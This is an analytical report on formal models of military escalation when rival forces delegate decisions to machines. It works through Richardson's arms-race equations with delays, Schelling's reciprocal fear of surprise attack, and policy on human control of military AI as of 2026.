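# Formal models of escalation when both sides delegate decisions to machines

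## What it means to hand escalation decisions to machines

Armed forces use machines to detect attacks, to recommend responses and, in some defensive systems, to fire. When two rivals both do this, their machines respond to each other, and a crisis can pass through several steps before any person has assessed the first. Researchers study this problem with formal models, which are simplified mathematical descriptions of how rivals respond to each other. Many of these models predate the machines and come from Cold War work on arms races, deterrence and false alarms. The main dispute is whether escalation between automated forces is inherently unstable, or unstable only under certain conditions that governments could change.

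A hypothetical exchange shows what is at issue. Two hostile fleets sail within range of each other during a tense week. A missile skimming the waves at 300 metres per second comes over a ship's radar horizon roughly 28 kilometres away and arrives about a minute and a half later, so both fleets have set their defences to react without waiting for an order. Then:

1. Fleet A's radar software classifies a patch of sea clutter as an incoming missile. There is no missile.
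2. A's defence system points its targeting radar along that bearing and launches two interceptors. Fleet B happens to lie further out on the same bearing.
3. B's system detects the targeting radar and the launches. Its rules treat the combination as an attack, so it fires anti-ship missiles at the ship that launched.
4. A's system detects real missiles. It fires interceptors at them, and anti-ship missiles at the ship they came from.

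All of this could take less than half a minute. Only the radar software makes a false detection. B's system correctly detects the radar and the launches but misclassifies their purpose, and that classification has become correct by the time A's system fires at B's ships.

Several changes would have stopped the exchange. With five minutes between replies, an officer on A would have noticed that no missile had arrived. A better radar would have ignored the clutter. B's rules call for fire at the launching ship because a ship that waits may sink before it can answer, and if waiting were safe, B's officers could have written milder rules. If the rules had allowed B's system only to shoot down whatever came close, A's interceptors would have dropped into the sea and the exchange would have ended. Speed, error, the advantage of moving first and the instructions given to the machines are thus four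 separate causes, and people arguing about automated escalation often blame one for the effects of another.

### Escalation, delegation and the loop

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) uses a definition from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, under which the increase must also cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. A human commander's threshold is a judgment that the commander can change as a crisis develops, whereas an automated system applies whatever threshold people gave it, and the other side may not know where that threshold lies.

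Delegation means letting a machine choose a response under rules that people set beforehand, whether or not a person can still stop it. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes automated self-defence, which is delegation in this sense, from decision support, where a system predicts or recommends and a person decides. The distinction is less clear in practice because of automation bias, which Erskine and Miller describe as the human tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. A commander who approves every recommendation within seconds makes the decision in little more than a formal sense.

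The usual terms describe a person's remaining role by position relative to the loop of detecting, deciding and acting. A human *in* the loop must approve each action, a human *on* the loop can veto it, and a human *out of* the loop has no part once the system is on. An officer in the loop on ship A would have had to approve the two interceptors within perhaps a minute. An officer on the loop could have cancelled them if he had noticed in time. The difference between being on the loop and out of it shrinks at machine speed, meaning a cycle too short for a person to judge each step, because a veto is useless if it expires before anyone has read the screen.

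Escalation that no government wanted is accidental if it results from an error or malfunction, such as the radar software's phantom missile. It is inadvertent if it results from a deliberate act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw. For example, A's officers chose to have their system switch on its targeting radar and launch at once, which they considered purely defensive, but B's system treated it as an attack. Johnson notes that one chain of events can contain both kinds, as this one does. Better sensors would prevent some accidents, but they would not help with a deliberate act that the other side misreads.

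The affected side may be unable to tell an accident from a deliberate act. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts from both countries warned about AI disrupting a state's nuclear command network or starting a military cyber operation. Leaders in Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to judge whether the other government was behind it.

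### Formal models and equilibrium

A formal model leaves out most of the situation it describes. The modeller specifies who acts, what each side can do, what it knows and what it wants, or simply how strongly it responds to the other, and then works out what must follow. Whether that conclusion holds in a real confrontation depends on whether the assumptions do. The model is still useful because it can show that a seemingly obvious conclusion rests on an unstated assumption.

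Some models track quantities over time, as Richardson's equations do for the armaments of two rival states. An equilibrium in such a model is a level at which both sides stop changing because the upward and downward pressures cancel out. An equilibrium may be stable, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, or unstable, like a ball balanced on top of an upturned bowl, which rolls away after a small nudge.

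Game theory models each side's choices. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each side, such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. Suppose each of two fleets can wait or fire, with made-up scores for the outcomes. If both wait, each gets 0. If one fires while the other waits, the shooter gets −2 because it has started a war, and the target gets −10. If both fire, each gets −8. Both waiting is an equilibrium, since a fleet that fired alone would get −2 instead of 0. Both firing is also an equilibrium, since a fleet that waited alone would get −10 instead of −8. Two rational fleets can therefore end up at peace or at war, depending on what each expects the other to do.

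### Three meanings of "unstable"

People who call automated escalation unstable may mean that small disturbances grow. If each system answers with 1.2 times the force it has just met, the force after ten replies is about six times what it was at the start. At 0.8 times, it falls to about a tenth. The growth is called a runaway when each response provokes a larger one and there is no level at which both sides stop. If replies come every second instead of every day, the force reaches the sixfold level in ten seconds instead of ten days, but in this simple model whether it grows at all depends on the strength of each reply, not the speed. Real replies also arrive late and overlap, which makes the effect of speed more complicated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists feedback loops of this general kind among the dangers of AI systems that adapt to one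 another.

A crisis can also be unstable because each side gains by striking first. Strategists use the term crisis stability for a situation in which neither side has this first-strike incentive, meaning that neither expects to do better by attacking first than by waiting to see whether the other attacks. Instability of this kind doesn't require gradual escalation, since two fleets can stay at a constant level of alert for a week before one of them fires everything it has. Automation can strengthen or weaken the incentive. A defence that reliably stops an opening salvo makes the salvo less attractive, but a force that cannot fight without its data networks invites an attack on them. Johnson describes how dependence on a resource that an enemy can exploit gives both sides reasons to pre-empt. Believing that the attacker has the advantage may be enough to create the incentive, even if the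 belief is wrong. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) compares today's widespread assumption that AI favours the attacker with the faith in the offensive before 1914, which trench warfare disproved only after the war had begun.

Another possibility is that errors spread faster than anyone catches them. If a system replies every three seconds and an officer needs thirty to recognise that a threat isn't real, the system will have sent ten replies before the officer can correct the error. Speed is a cause here, because the same officer would have been in time if the replies were a minute apart. The number of connected systems also matters. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors that would be acceptable in isolation can compound when many agents interact.

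The answer can differ for each meaning. Systems that always respond with less force than the other side used will settle down after a disturbance, but they may still sink a ship by mistake in the first exchange. Flawless sensors would prevent the false missile detection but would not reduce the advantage of firing first. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. Pausing both sides' automated responses gives people time to find an error, but it also creates an opportunity to attack if one side can gain by attacking during the pause.

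### The flash war claim and its critics

Claims that automated forces could produce a "flash war" tend not to distinguish between these meanings. The term is modelled on the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down and back up within minutes. Similarly, opposing military systems could escalate an incident into serious fighting that neither government had chosen, before either knew it had begun. Erskine and Miller suggest that this might start with volatile interactions between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles, or with automated responses to cyberattacks. Johnson adds that shorter decision times speed up the spiral of action and reaction once fighting is under way, and leave fewer options and less time for de-escalation.

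These arguments show that the mechanism could run, but give little indication of how often it would run to the end, which depends on details like B's rule about firing at the launching ship. The term is also used loosely. AI Frontiers applies it to bad decisions by hurried people, because manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, detected late, could cut the time for judging a nuclear attack from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to under 10. People make all the decisions in that scenario, so keeping a human in the loop would not prevent it.

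Critics of the claim reply that governments also see the danger and will delegate less the greater it is. This argument is most developed for nuclear launch. AI Frontiers argues that no data exist from which a machine could learn to fight a nuclear war, and that an enemy might manipulate the inputs of any system used for this. Leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not hand over the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch. There is also little military need to delegate, because nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance, and finding these a few seconds faster is of little use. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

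I find no reason in this argument to expect the same caution lower down.

Conventional war does reward quick reactions, and Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous systems to have an advantage over those that wait for a person. AI Frontiers concedes much of this. Because no state reveals what its military AI can do, it says, the first direct collision between opposing systems will probably happen in a live crisis, where miscalculation is "almost certain". A flash war can happen without any machine having launch authority, if machines can start a conventional fight between nuclear powers and leaders then have only minutes to understand it.

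### How far delegation has gone by December 2026

Decision support is now routine in war. Erskine and Miller cite the systems that recommended targets to Israeli forces in Gaza. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to AI Frontiers, US and Israeli forces used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts and to sort potential targets into thousands of strikes, and US forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran used AI to track and target tankers and helicopters. One military analysis described the resulting hunt for launchers as a months-long "90-second war". People chose to start the war, and this account gives no evidence that a machine widened it, but the targeting cycle was already almost too fast for a person to review.

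Automated defence is much older. In 1980 the US Navy began fitting ships with the Phalanx, a gun that can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a further command. US policy on such weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase still lacks a clear definition. The directive therefore leaves open whether a person must be in the loop or only on the loop.

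US policy is moving towards more autonomy. In June 2026 President Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and on December 2 Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a memo with deadlines for setting it up.

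Nuclear launch is the exception, though the limits on delegating it are weaker than their reputation suggests. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This wording covers the decision itself but does not mention the early-warning systems used to alert leaders to an attack, or the software that might propose a response. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

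Congress may ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for 2027 that would do so. The draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, according to the Arms Control Association. The House passed its own version of the bill on July 22, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

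Washington and Beijing have meanwhile made statements about AI that extend beyond nuclear weapons. After Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, China affirmed in its account that AI must stay under human control, and the United States announced in its own account a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan observes that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification, and classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

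On November 20, after a further meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The commitment not to let AI act alone seems to be narrower. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes it as covering "major" military strikes, and adds that neither side has explained how it will work. The word "major" matters because the two interceptors launched at a patch of sea clutter in the exchange between the fleets were not a major strike, yet they were enough to cause escalation.

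## Richardson's equations when reactions speed up

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who worked on the mathematics of the weather, began to express the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He published a first version in 1919, but the equations became widely known only in 1960, seven years after his death, through his book *Arms and Insecurity*. The equations describe two rivals who each arm because the other does. They are useful for isolating the effect of speed because they leave out false alarms and any advantage in attacking first.

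### The equations and the condition for stability

Let x be the level of arms of country A and y that of country B. The two levels change over time t as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The expression dx/dt is the rate at which A's level is rising at a given moment, or falling if it is negative. The term ky is A's reaction to B. If the reaction coefficient k is 0.8 per year and B has 10 units of arms, B's arms push A's level up by 8 units a year. The term −ax is restraint. Arms cost money and tire the public, so the more A has, the more its own level holds back further increases. The restraint coefficient a measures how strong this effect is. The constant g is what Richardson called grievance, a push towards arming that would remain even if neither side had weapons. It is negative if A is well disposed towards B. In the second equation, l, b and h have the same meanings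 for B.

A's level stops changing when dx/dt is zero, which happens at x = (ky + g)/a. So if B permanently raised its level by one unit, A would eventually settle k/a units higher. By the same reasoning, B settles l/b units higher for every extra unit that A holds. One extra unit on B's side therefore comes back to B, by way of A, as kl/ab units. If that number is below 1, the echoes fade and the levels settle. If it is above 1, the levels run away. The condition for stability is

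ab > kl

This argument treats the two sides as if they took turns. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, give the derivation for sides that adjust continuously. Any disturbance is a mixture of two patterns, and each pattern grows or shrinks at its own constant rate, known as an eigenvalue. The two rates are

½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

Both patterns die out if both rates are negative, which requires a + b to be larger than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling gives ab > kl again. When the countries are alike, so that a = b and k = l, one pattern has both countries rising together, and this joint rise changes at the rate k − a. In the other, one country rises while its rival falls by the same amount, and this difference changes at the rate −(k + a). The difference therefore always dies out, and only the joint rise can grow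 without limit.

Suppose an invented pair of countries has a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.8 per year, with g = h = 1. Then ab is 1 and kl is 0.64, so the pair is stable. Each country would settle at a level of 1 on its own, but settles at 5 when the two react to each other. If both reaction coefficients rise to 1.2, kl becomes 1.44, and the levels never settle but eventually double about every three and a half years.

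The grievances g and h do not appear in the condition. Doubling both in the stable example doubles the resting level to 10 but cannot start a runaway arms race. Two governments with no grievances can still enter one if they react strongly enough to each other. Suppose the reaction coefficients are 1.2 and g and h are both −1, so that each side would disarm if left alone. The balance point at 5 is unstable. From a level of 4 both countries disarm, and from 6 both arm without end, so a single mistaken increase could move them from disarming to arming. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions, represented by g and h, is really defensiveness, represented by k and l.

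Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, warns against confusing stability in Richardson's sense with strategic stability. Two sides that are stable in Richardson's sense may still lack crisis stability. Richardson supposed that unlimited growth in arms would end in war, though in principle it could end in bankruptcy.

### From armaments to moves in a crisis

Applying these equations to a crisis is an analogy. Richardson meant them to describe arsenals that grow over years. In a crisis, x would have to stand for something like the share of a fleet's weapons that are ready to fire, or the number of strikes it launches per hour, and there is no general reason to expect such a quantity to follow the same equations.

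The analogy is old, however. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding reinterpreted x and y as levels of hostility, and Beckmann and colleagues treat them as levels of escalation. In *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process*, Lowe and Alcock (1969) replaced arms spending with total casualties and concluded that the equations described the escalation in Vietnam. They did not confirm their broader hypothesis that an escalating limited war is less calculated and more irrational than a declared one.

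Richardson's equations suit machines better than governments in one respect. Smith quotes Richardson's remark that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A system with fixed rules does not stop to think, because the officers who wrote the rules did the thinking beforehand. If a system's rule is to answer with 80 per cent of whatever the enemy has committed, a constant coefficient describes it fairly well, at least until someone changes the rule.

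The effect of automation on restraint, represented by a and b, is harder to work out. Smith points out that these coefficients could stand for exhaustion, the speed at which a country moves towards the level it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. Although the equations look the same in each case, automation would affect each of these differently. A faster system will reach a given level of force sooner and also come down from it sooner. It will run out of ammunition sooner only if it fires more. If restraint consists of officers telling the system to stop, it will still be only as fast as the officers.

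A real level of hostility cannot grow forever. Beckmann and colleagues suggest reading a runaway as growth up to some threshold where the conflict changes in nature, such as the outbreak of open fighting. They also try a version in which each side's hostility rises or falls by a fixed step at every small encounter, and is more likely to rise the more hostile the other side is. Because that probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, the total push has a ceiling, and their version has a stable resting level. For two fleets, however, that might be the level at which both are firing everything they have.

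### What a delay does

Governments don't respond to each other at once. Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, wrote a version of the equations in which every response depends on how things stood some time earlier:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g

The symbol τ (tau) is the delay, and y(t − τ) is B's level of arms τ earlier. A therefore reacts to an outdated level of B's arms, and its restraint depends on an outdated level of its own. The equation for B has the same form.

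Hill's paper contained an error that went uncorrected for almost half a century. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, proved that a pair with ab > kl stays stable if, and only if, the delay is shorter than

τ₋ = π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

which is exactly one third of the delay that Hill thought tolerable. The formula looks less forbidding when rearranged:

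τ₋ = π / [(a + b) + √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

All the coefficients are now in the denominator, so higher rates lower the limit on delay. For the invented pair, with a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.8, the limit is π/3.6, or about 0.87 years, compared with 2.6 years under Hill's condition. The figures for this pair throughout this section are this report's own calculations from the equations, not results from the papers.

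The proof examines how delay affects each pattern of disturbance. Without delay, a pattern shrinks at a rate of r times its current size. With a delay of τ, the rate is r times the size it had τ earlier. The pattern still dies out if rτ is below π/2, about 1.57. At exactly π/2 it oscillates forever with constant amplitude, and above π/2 the oscillations grow. As the delay increases, the pattern that shrinks fastest without delay reaches this limit first, because it has the largest r.

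The same thing happens in a shower when the hot water arrives late. A person keeps turning the tap up because the water is still cold, then turns it down too far when the heat arrives. In the equations, restraint responds to an earlier level. When A's level falls back to its resting point, restraint is still responding to the earlier high and pushes the level below that point. Later, restraint is too weak because it is responding to the earlier low. At the limit, one full swing takes four times the delay, or about three and a half years for the invented pair.

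When the delay exceeds the limit, the swings in Hill's equations grow without bound, which no real arsenal could do. Faria and Martynyuk therefore add hostility that changes with the level of arms in a more complicated way. If hostility grows more slowly when arsenals are very large, because people tire of hating, the swings are likely to settle into a repeating cycle of build-up and relaxation. If hostility grows faster when arsenals are large, there is no stable cycle near the resting level, and a technical failure or a provocation can set off a runaway arms race. In either case, lengthening the delay further does not restore stability.

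These results assume constant coefficients, which is a strong assumption in a crisis. Faria and Martynyuk also have tests for coefficients that change over time, but these guarantee much less. If a pair's coefficients vary but neither their sum nor the ratio of reaction to restraint ever exceeds the invented pair's, one test guarantees stability only for delays below about 0.11 years. Longer delays might still be safe, but the test cannot show that.

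### Slow decisions or slow restraint

Faria and Martynyuk read their result as a warning against slow decisions. They conclude that there is a reaction time "beyond which peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it". Their examples of delay are gathering intelligence, debating in parliament and building factories, though they use hypersonic weapons and cyber technology to introduce the problem. If this reading is right, the result is an argument for automation, since machines shorten the delay.

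I don't think the equations support it, at least not in that general form.

The oscillation can occur without rivalry. When k and l are zero, so that neither country responds to the other, the invented pair still becomes unstable at a delay of 1.57 years, because each country responds too late to its own level. Adding rivalry lowers this limit, but never below half its value, however strong the reactions are, as long as ab stays above kl. Faria and Martynyuk leave open whether more aggressive countries have less right to "think slowly", but in their formula such countries become unstable at shorter delays, by a factor of at most two.

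The oscillation starts as a see-saw, with one country's level high while its rival's is low, and not as the spiral people fear, in which each provokes the other to new heights. The see-saw becomes unstable first because it has the larger r. For the invented pair, r is 1.8 for the see-saw and 0.2 for the joint rise, so the joint rise becomes unstable only at a delay of 7.9 years, nine times the see-saw's limit of 0.87 years. Between those two delays, the swings keep growing while the two countries' combined total stays constant. This could well be dangerous, since each country is periodically much weaker than its rival.

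The clearest test is to separate the two delays. Suppose that A is slow to react to B but knows its own level and adjusts to it immediately:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t) + g

A navy is roughly in this position if its officers take an hour to decide how to answer an enemy move but know at any moment what their own ships are doing. In *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* (2014), the control engineers Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson proved a general theorem that covers this case. It applies to systems whose quantities never fall below zero and in which an increase in one quantity never pushes another down. If such a system also meets a condition on how its responses scale, it is stable with delays exactly when it is stable without them. The theorem holds for delays of any finite length, even if they differ between the two sides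 and change over time.

When g and h are zero or positive, the equations for slow reaction and prompt restraint meet these requirements. So if ab exceeds kl, the system stays stable whether officers take an hour or a month to answer the enemy. A responds late to B's increase, and B responds later still to A's answer, but each response is smaller than the one before, and each side's restraint acts on its current level.

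Slow restraint destabilises the pair. Restraint can be slow in an arms race, because weapons that a government ordered years ago keep arriving after it has decided to cut back, so the warning has some force there. For a crisis, the lesson is almost the reverse of the general one, because in these equations it is harmful to be slow to stop but not to be slow in deciding whether to escalate. Pauses would therefore do harm in this model if they delayed orders to stand down as well as orders to fire.

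### What happens at machine speed

The invented pair can also represent two fleets in a crisis, with x and y measuring the force each commits and time measured in hours instead of years. With a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.8, and with reaction and restraint delayed by the same amount, the fleets can tolerate a delay of up to 0.87 hours, or 52 minutes.

Suppose both fleets automate and all four coefficients rise tenfold, so that a = b = 10 and k = l = 8. The condition ab > kl still holds, since 100 is more than 64, but the tolerable delay falls tenfold, to 0.087 hours, or about five minutes. With a half-hour response delay, the system was stable at the old rates but is far past the limit at the new ones. Speed is dangerous here because the coefficients rose without a matching cut in the delay.

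If the delay also falls tenfold, to three minutes, stability does not change. The equations describe the same crisis running ten times as fast. A small rise on both sides that took three and a half hours to halve now halves in 21 minutes. But a person has only a tenth of the time to intervene, so errors are harder to correct.

If only the reactions speed up, however, the fleets' commitments grow exponentially even with no delay. With k = l = 8 and a = b still at 1, kl is 64, well above ab, which is 1. The commitments double every six minutes, and in an hour they would grow about a thousandfold if the fleets had that much to commit. This happens without either side making an error or wanting to strike first, because their reactions to each other are stronger than their restraint.

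One fleet can cause a runaway alone, since the condition depends on the product of k and l. If only A's reactions rise tenfold, kl is 6.4 and the pair still runs away. B could prevent this by cutting its own reaction coefficient from 0.8 to below 0.125. An example by Faria and Martynyuk is similarly lopsided. One country's reaction coefficient is 3 and its restraint coefficient only 2, but the pair is stable as long as the delay stays below 0.63 time units, because the other country's coefficients are 0.25 and 1. A cautious side can thus keep the pair stable even when its opponent is highly reactive.

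There remains the arrangement that seems most likely in practice, in which machines react immediately and human supervisors provide the restraint, late. For fleet A this gives

dx/dt = ky(t) − ax(t − τ) + g

At the original rates, the limit on the supervisors' delay τ is about 1.07 hours, or 64 minutes. A joint rise s now changes at the rate 0.8s(t) − s(t − τ). A steady oscillation with frequency ω requires cos(ωτ) = 0.8 and sin(ωτ) = ω, so ω is 0.6, ωτ is about 0.64, and τ is about 1.07. If all four coefficients rise tenfold, the limit falls to a tenth of this, or about six and a half minutes.

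Making the reactions immediate while leaving the supervisors as they were cuts the time for stopping a joint escalation, in which both fleets climb together, from 7.9 hours to 64 minutes. This joint rise is now the first pattern to fail, so 64 minutes is also the overall limit, slightly longer than the 52 minutes when everything was late. With supervisors slower than about 2.3 hours, a sudden disturbance keeps climbing without oscillating.

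| Rates (a = b; k = l) | What is late | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1; 0.8 | Reaction and restraint | 52 minutes |
| 10; 8 | Reaction and restraint | 5.2 minutes |
| 1; 8 | Nothing | None; the fleets run away anyway |
| 1; 0.8 | Reaction only | No limit |
| 1; 0.8 | Restraint only | 64 minutes |
| 10; 8 | Restraint only | 6.4 minutes |

In this model, whether automation is destabilising depends on what it speeds up. Speeding up the whole rule, including restraint, multiplies all the coefficients equally and so does not affect stability. If machines handle escalation but people still handle de-escalation, the reaction coefficients rise while the restraint coefficients do not, which can make the system unstable. Building restraint into the machine avoids this problem, but people still have less time to catch mistakes.

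The result for faster reactions also depends on fleets responding to each other's *level*. Beckmann and colleagues examine a variant in which each side responds to the *change* in the other's level. A fleet following this rule answers ten new missile launches and ignores the hundred missiles that were already in the air. This variant is stable if each side answers an increase with a smaller one. The reaction coefficient is then a ratio with no unit of time, like the 0.8 or 1.2 in a series of replies, so a faster machine with the same rule doesn't change it. Beckmann and colleagues find this variant more plausible than the original. I would hesitate to choose between the two variants for machines in general, because either rule could be programmed into a weapon.

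Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. Suppose a third fleet like the others joins the invented example at the original rates. Each fleet then reacts to two rivals with a coefficient of 0.8 each. The total of 1.6 exceeds its restraint of 1, so the three fleets are unstable together.

### How well the equations fit real rivals

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as it should in an unstable pair, and he took this as support. He also knew that the pattern was not general, since by his own count historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. Smith explains that exponential growth also proves little about whether the two sides were reacting to each other, because spending would follow the same curve if each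 side's arms industry were pushing it up or if both sides were responding to a third country. Lowe and Alcock's curves for Vietnam are open to a similar doubt.

Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, looked for the reactions themselves in twelve supposed arms races, using a statistical method that tests whether one country's past spending helps to predict the other's. In most cases, the two countries' spending was independent. The rest showed some interdependence, but not in the form that Richardson's equations require. Smith reports that most surveys of this literature find limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. For a while, India and Pakistan looked like the best example of such reactions. Their military spending fitted an action-reaction process from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship then seems to have broken down, at about the time both became nuclear powers.

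Smith adds that even the positive results are suspect because Richardson never specified exactly what x and y measure or over what period. A researcher can therefore vary the measure, the period and the form of the equations until something fits. This freedom also makes the model hard to refute.

These findings apply only partly to automated weapons. A defence budget passes through ministries, parliaments and factories, so a response to the rival's budget could easily be lost along the way. A weapon that returns fire reacts because somebody programmed it to, and pricing programs that respond to each other have escalated in much the way the equations describe. The failure to find reactions in budgets is therefore weak evidence about whether machines react. The breakdown between India and Pakistan is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the model, because it suggests that coefficients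 estimated in one period may be useless in the next. A software update could change a weapon's coefficients overnight.

A test on a war raises doubts about restraint. Beckmann and colleagues studied Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1995 to 2003, including their war of 1998 to 2000, with a database that codes events from news reports. Each event is scored from −10 to 10 for how hostile or cooperative it is. They used the sum of the scores over time as a side's level and the daily scores as changes in that level. Before, during and after the war, each side's acts helped to predict the other's, as the reaction terms require. But a side's own level did not help to predict its next acts in any of the three periods, although the restraint term in every version of the equations implies that it should.

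Taken literally, reaction without restraint would make ab zero and a runaway certain. Yet the war had quiet stretches and ended in a ceasefire. Fighting came in three bursts, which matched major campaigns, and the rainy season held up motorised troops. Something therefore limited this war, but it did not act steadily and grow with the level of hostility, as Richardson's restraint term does. Beckmann and colleagues concede that their scores may measure hostility poorly, but they think it more likely that the model is wrong for a shooting war. They do not extend that conclusion to arms races. The evidence comes from a single war between two armies of people, and designers could give a machine a restraint term. Still, the case undermines the hope that a war will have restraint of Richardson's kind if nobody has designed it.

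The broadest evidence comes from *What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 475 international crises over roughly the last century to compare two classic accounts. In the deterrence model, crises escalate because threats are not credible, so a show of resolve should calm things down. The spiral model predicts that a show of resolve should make things worse, because threats provoke counter-threats. Richardson's equations, with their positive reaction coefficients, are in effect a mathematical spiral model.

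Expert readers and a language model coded the written history of each crisis, sentence by sentence, into acts such as mobilising, threatening, attacking and mediating. This produced 7,126 steps. A statistical model then used the acts so far to predict how many steps remained in the crisis, and Douglass and colleagues tested it on crises it had not been trained on. An act counted as escalatory if it made the model predict a longer crisis. Mobilisations, weapons tests and ultimatums tended to come before longer crises, which fits poorly with the deterrence model, and the spiral model does not easily explain why battles and attacks tended to come shortly before the end. Douglass and colleagues found support for neither model in its classic form. The results fit better with theories in which fighting ends a dispute by showing both sides who would win.

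They stress that these are correlations. Mediation, for example, may come late in a crisis because the crisis is already dying down. The study also cannot show what happens when automation speeds up responses, because each step is a sentence in a historical narrative and may cover an hour or a month. Its measure counts a crisis as short even if decisive violence ended it quickly, so the short crises may include the kind of rapid violence people fear in a flash war. Still, the study is strong evidence against assuming that each hostile act reliably produces another in crises run by people.

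A more basic objection is that neither side in Richardson's equations makes choices, looks ahead or notices that it is in a runaway. Beckmann and colleagues recount that researchers turned from such models to game theory because the models lacked explicit optimisation. Smith mentions that the economist Michael Intriligator tried to close this gap in 1975 by deriving equations of Richardson's type from the best strategies in a nuclear war. But Smith also quotes a later judgment that "no decision to use force per se appears in the model".

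This objection is close to fatal when the equations describe governments, since a government that sees its rival matching every move can change its policy. It has less force for machines during an exchange, because no one can rewrite k in the half minute between a false detection and a burning ship. But it applies fully to the earlier choice of k, since whoever chose it knew that the other side was choosing l. In the equations a high k has only drawbacks, so any sensible government would pick a low one. Real officers write aggressive rules because a ship that waits may be sunk, a risk that Richardson's equations leave out.

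## Models of the incentive to strike first

An officer may write an aggressive rule because a ship that holds fire when a rival is about to attack may be sunk. The officer weighs that risk against the risk of starting a needless fight by firing on a rival that meant no harm. Strategists began to model this choice in the late 1950s, when a surprise attack could have destroyed many American bombers on their airfields. They wanted to know when two sides that both prefer peace would attack anyway.

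### How each side's fear raises the other's

The economist Thomas Schelling named the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether two rational players who fully understand their predicament could still go to war because each fears the other's fear. In his example, a homeowner with a gun goes downstairs at night and finds an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

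In the version of the paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) first tried a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it should not, perhaps through a mistake or a moment of madness. If the rival's probability is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so waiting is better. If it is 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so attacking is better. In general, if a successful surprise is worth h and being surprised is worth −h, a side waits as long as the rival's probability of a senseless attack is below 1 − h, which is 0.5 in this example.

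Fear does not spiral in this game. Below the threshold, both sides can see that neither has reason to attack, so their fear of each other's fear gives them no added incentive to strike. Above it, the frightened side attacks, its rival foresees this and attacks too, and war is certain. In a 1989 article on crisis stability, the political scientist Robert Powell similarly argued that no dynamic of reciprocal fear exists between rational adversaries.

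Schelling's spiral requires sides whose probability of attacking can rise by degrees. Nervous people and voting committees meet this condition. A warning system can too, even if a perfectly rational government runs it, and Schelling called such a system "the rational, mechanical counterpart" of the homeowner's nerves. If its operators demand less evidence before reporting an attack, they will miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms, such as mistaking seagulls for bombers. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will therefore make its system more sensitive, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. Its rival notices and makes its own system more sensitive in response.

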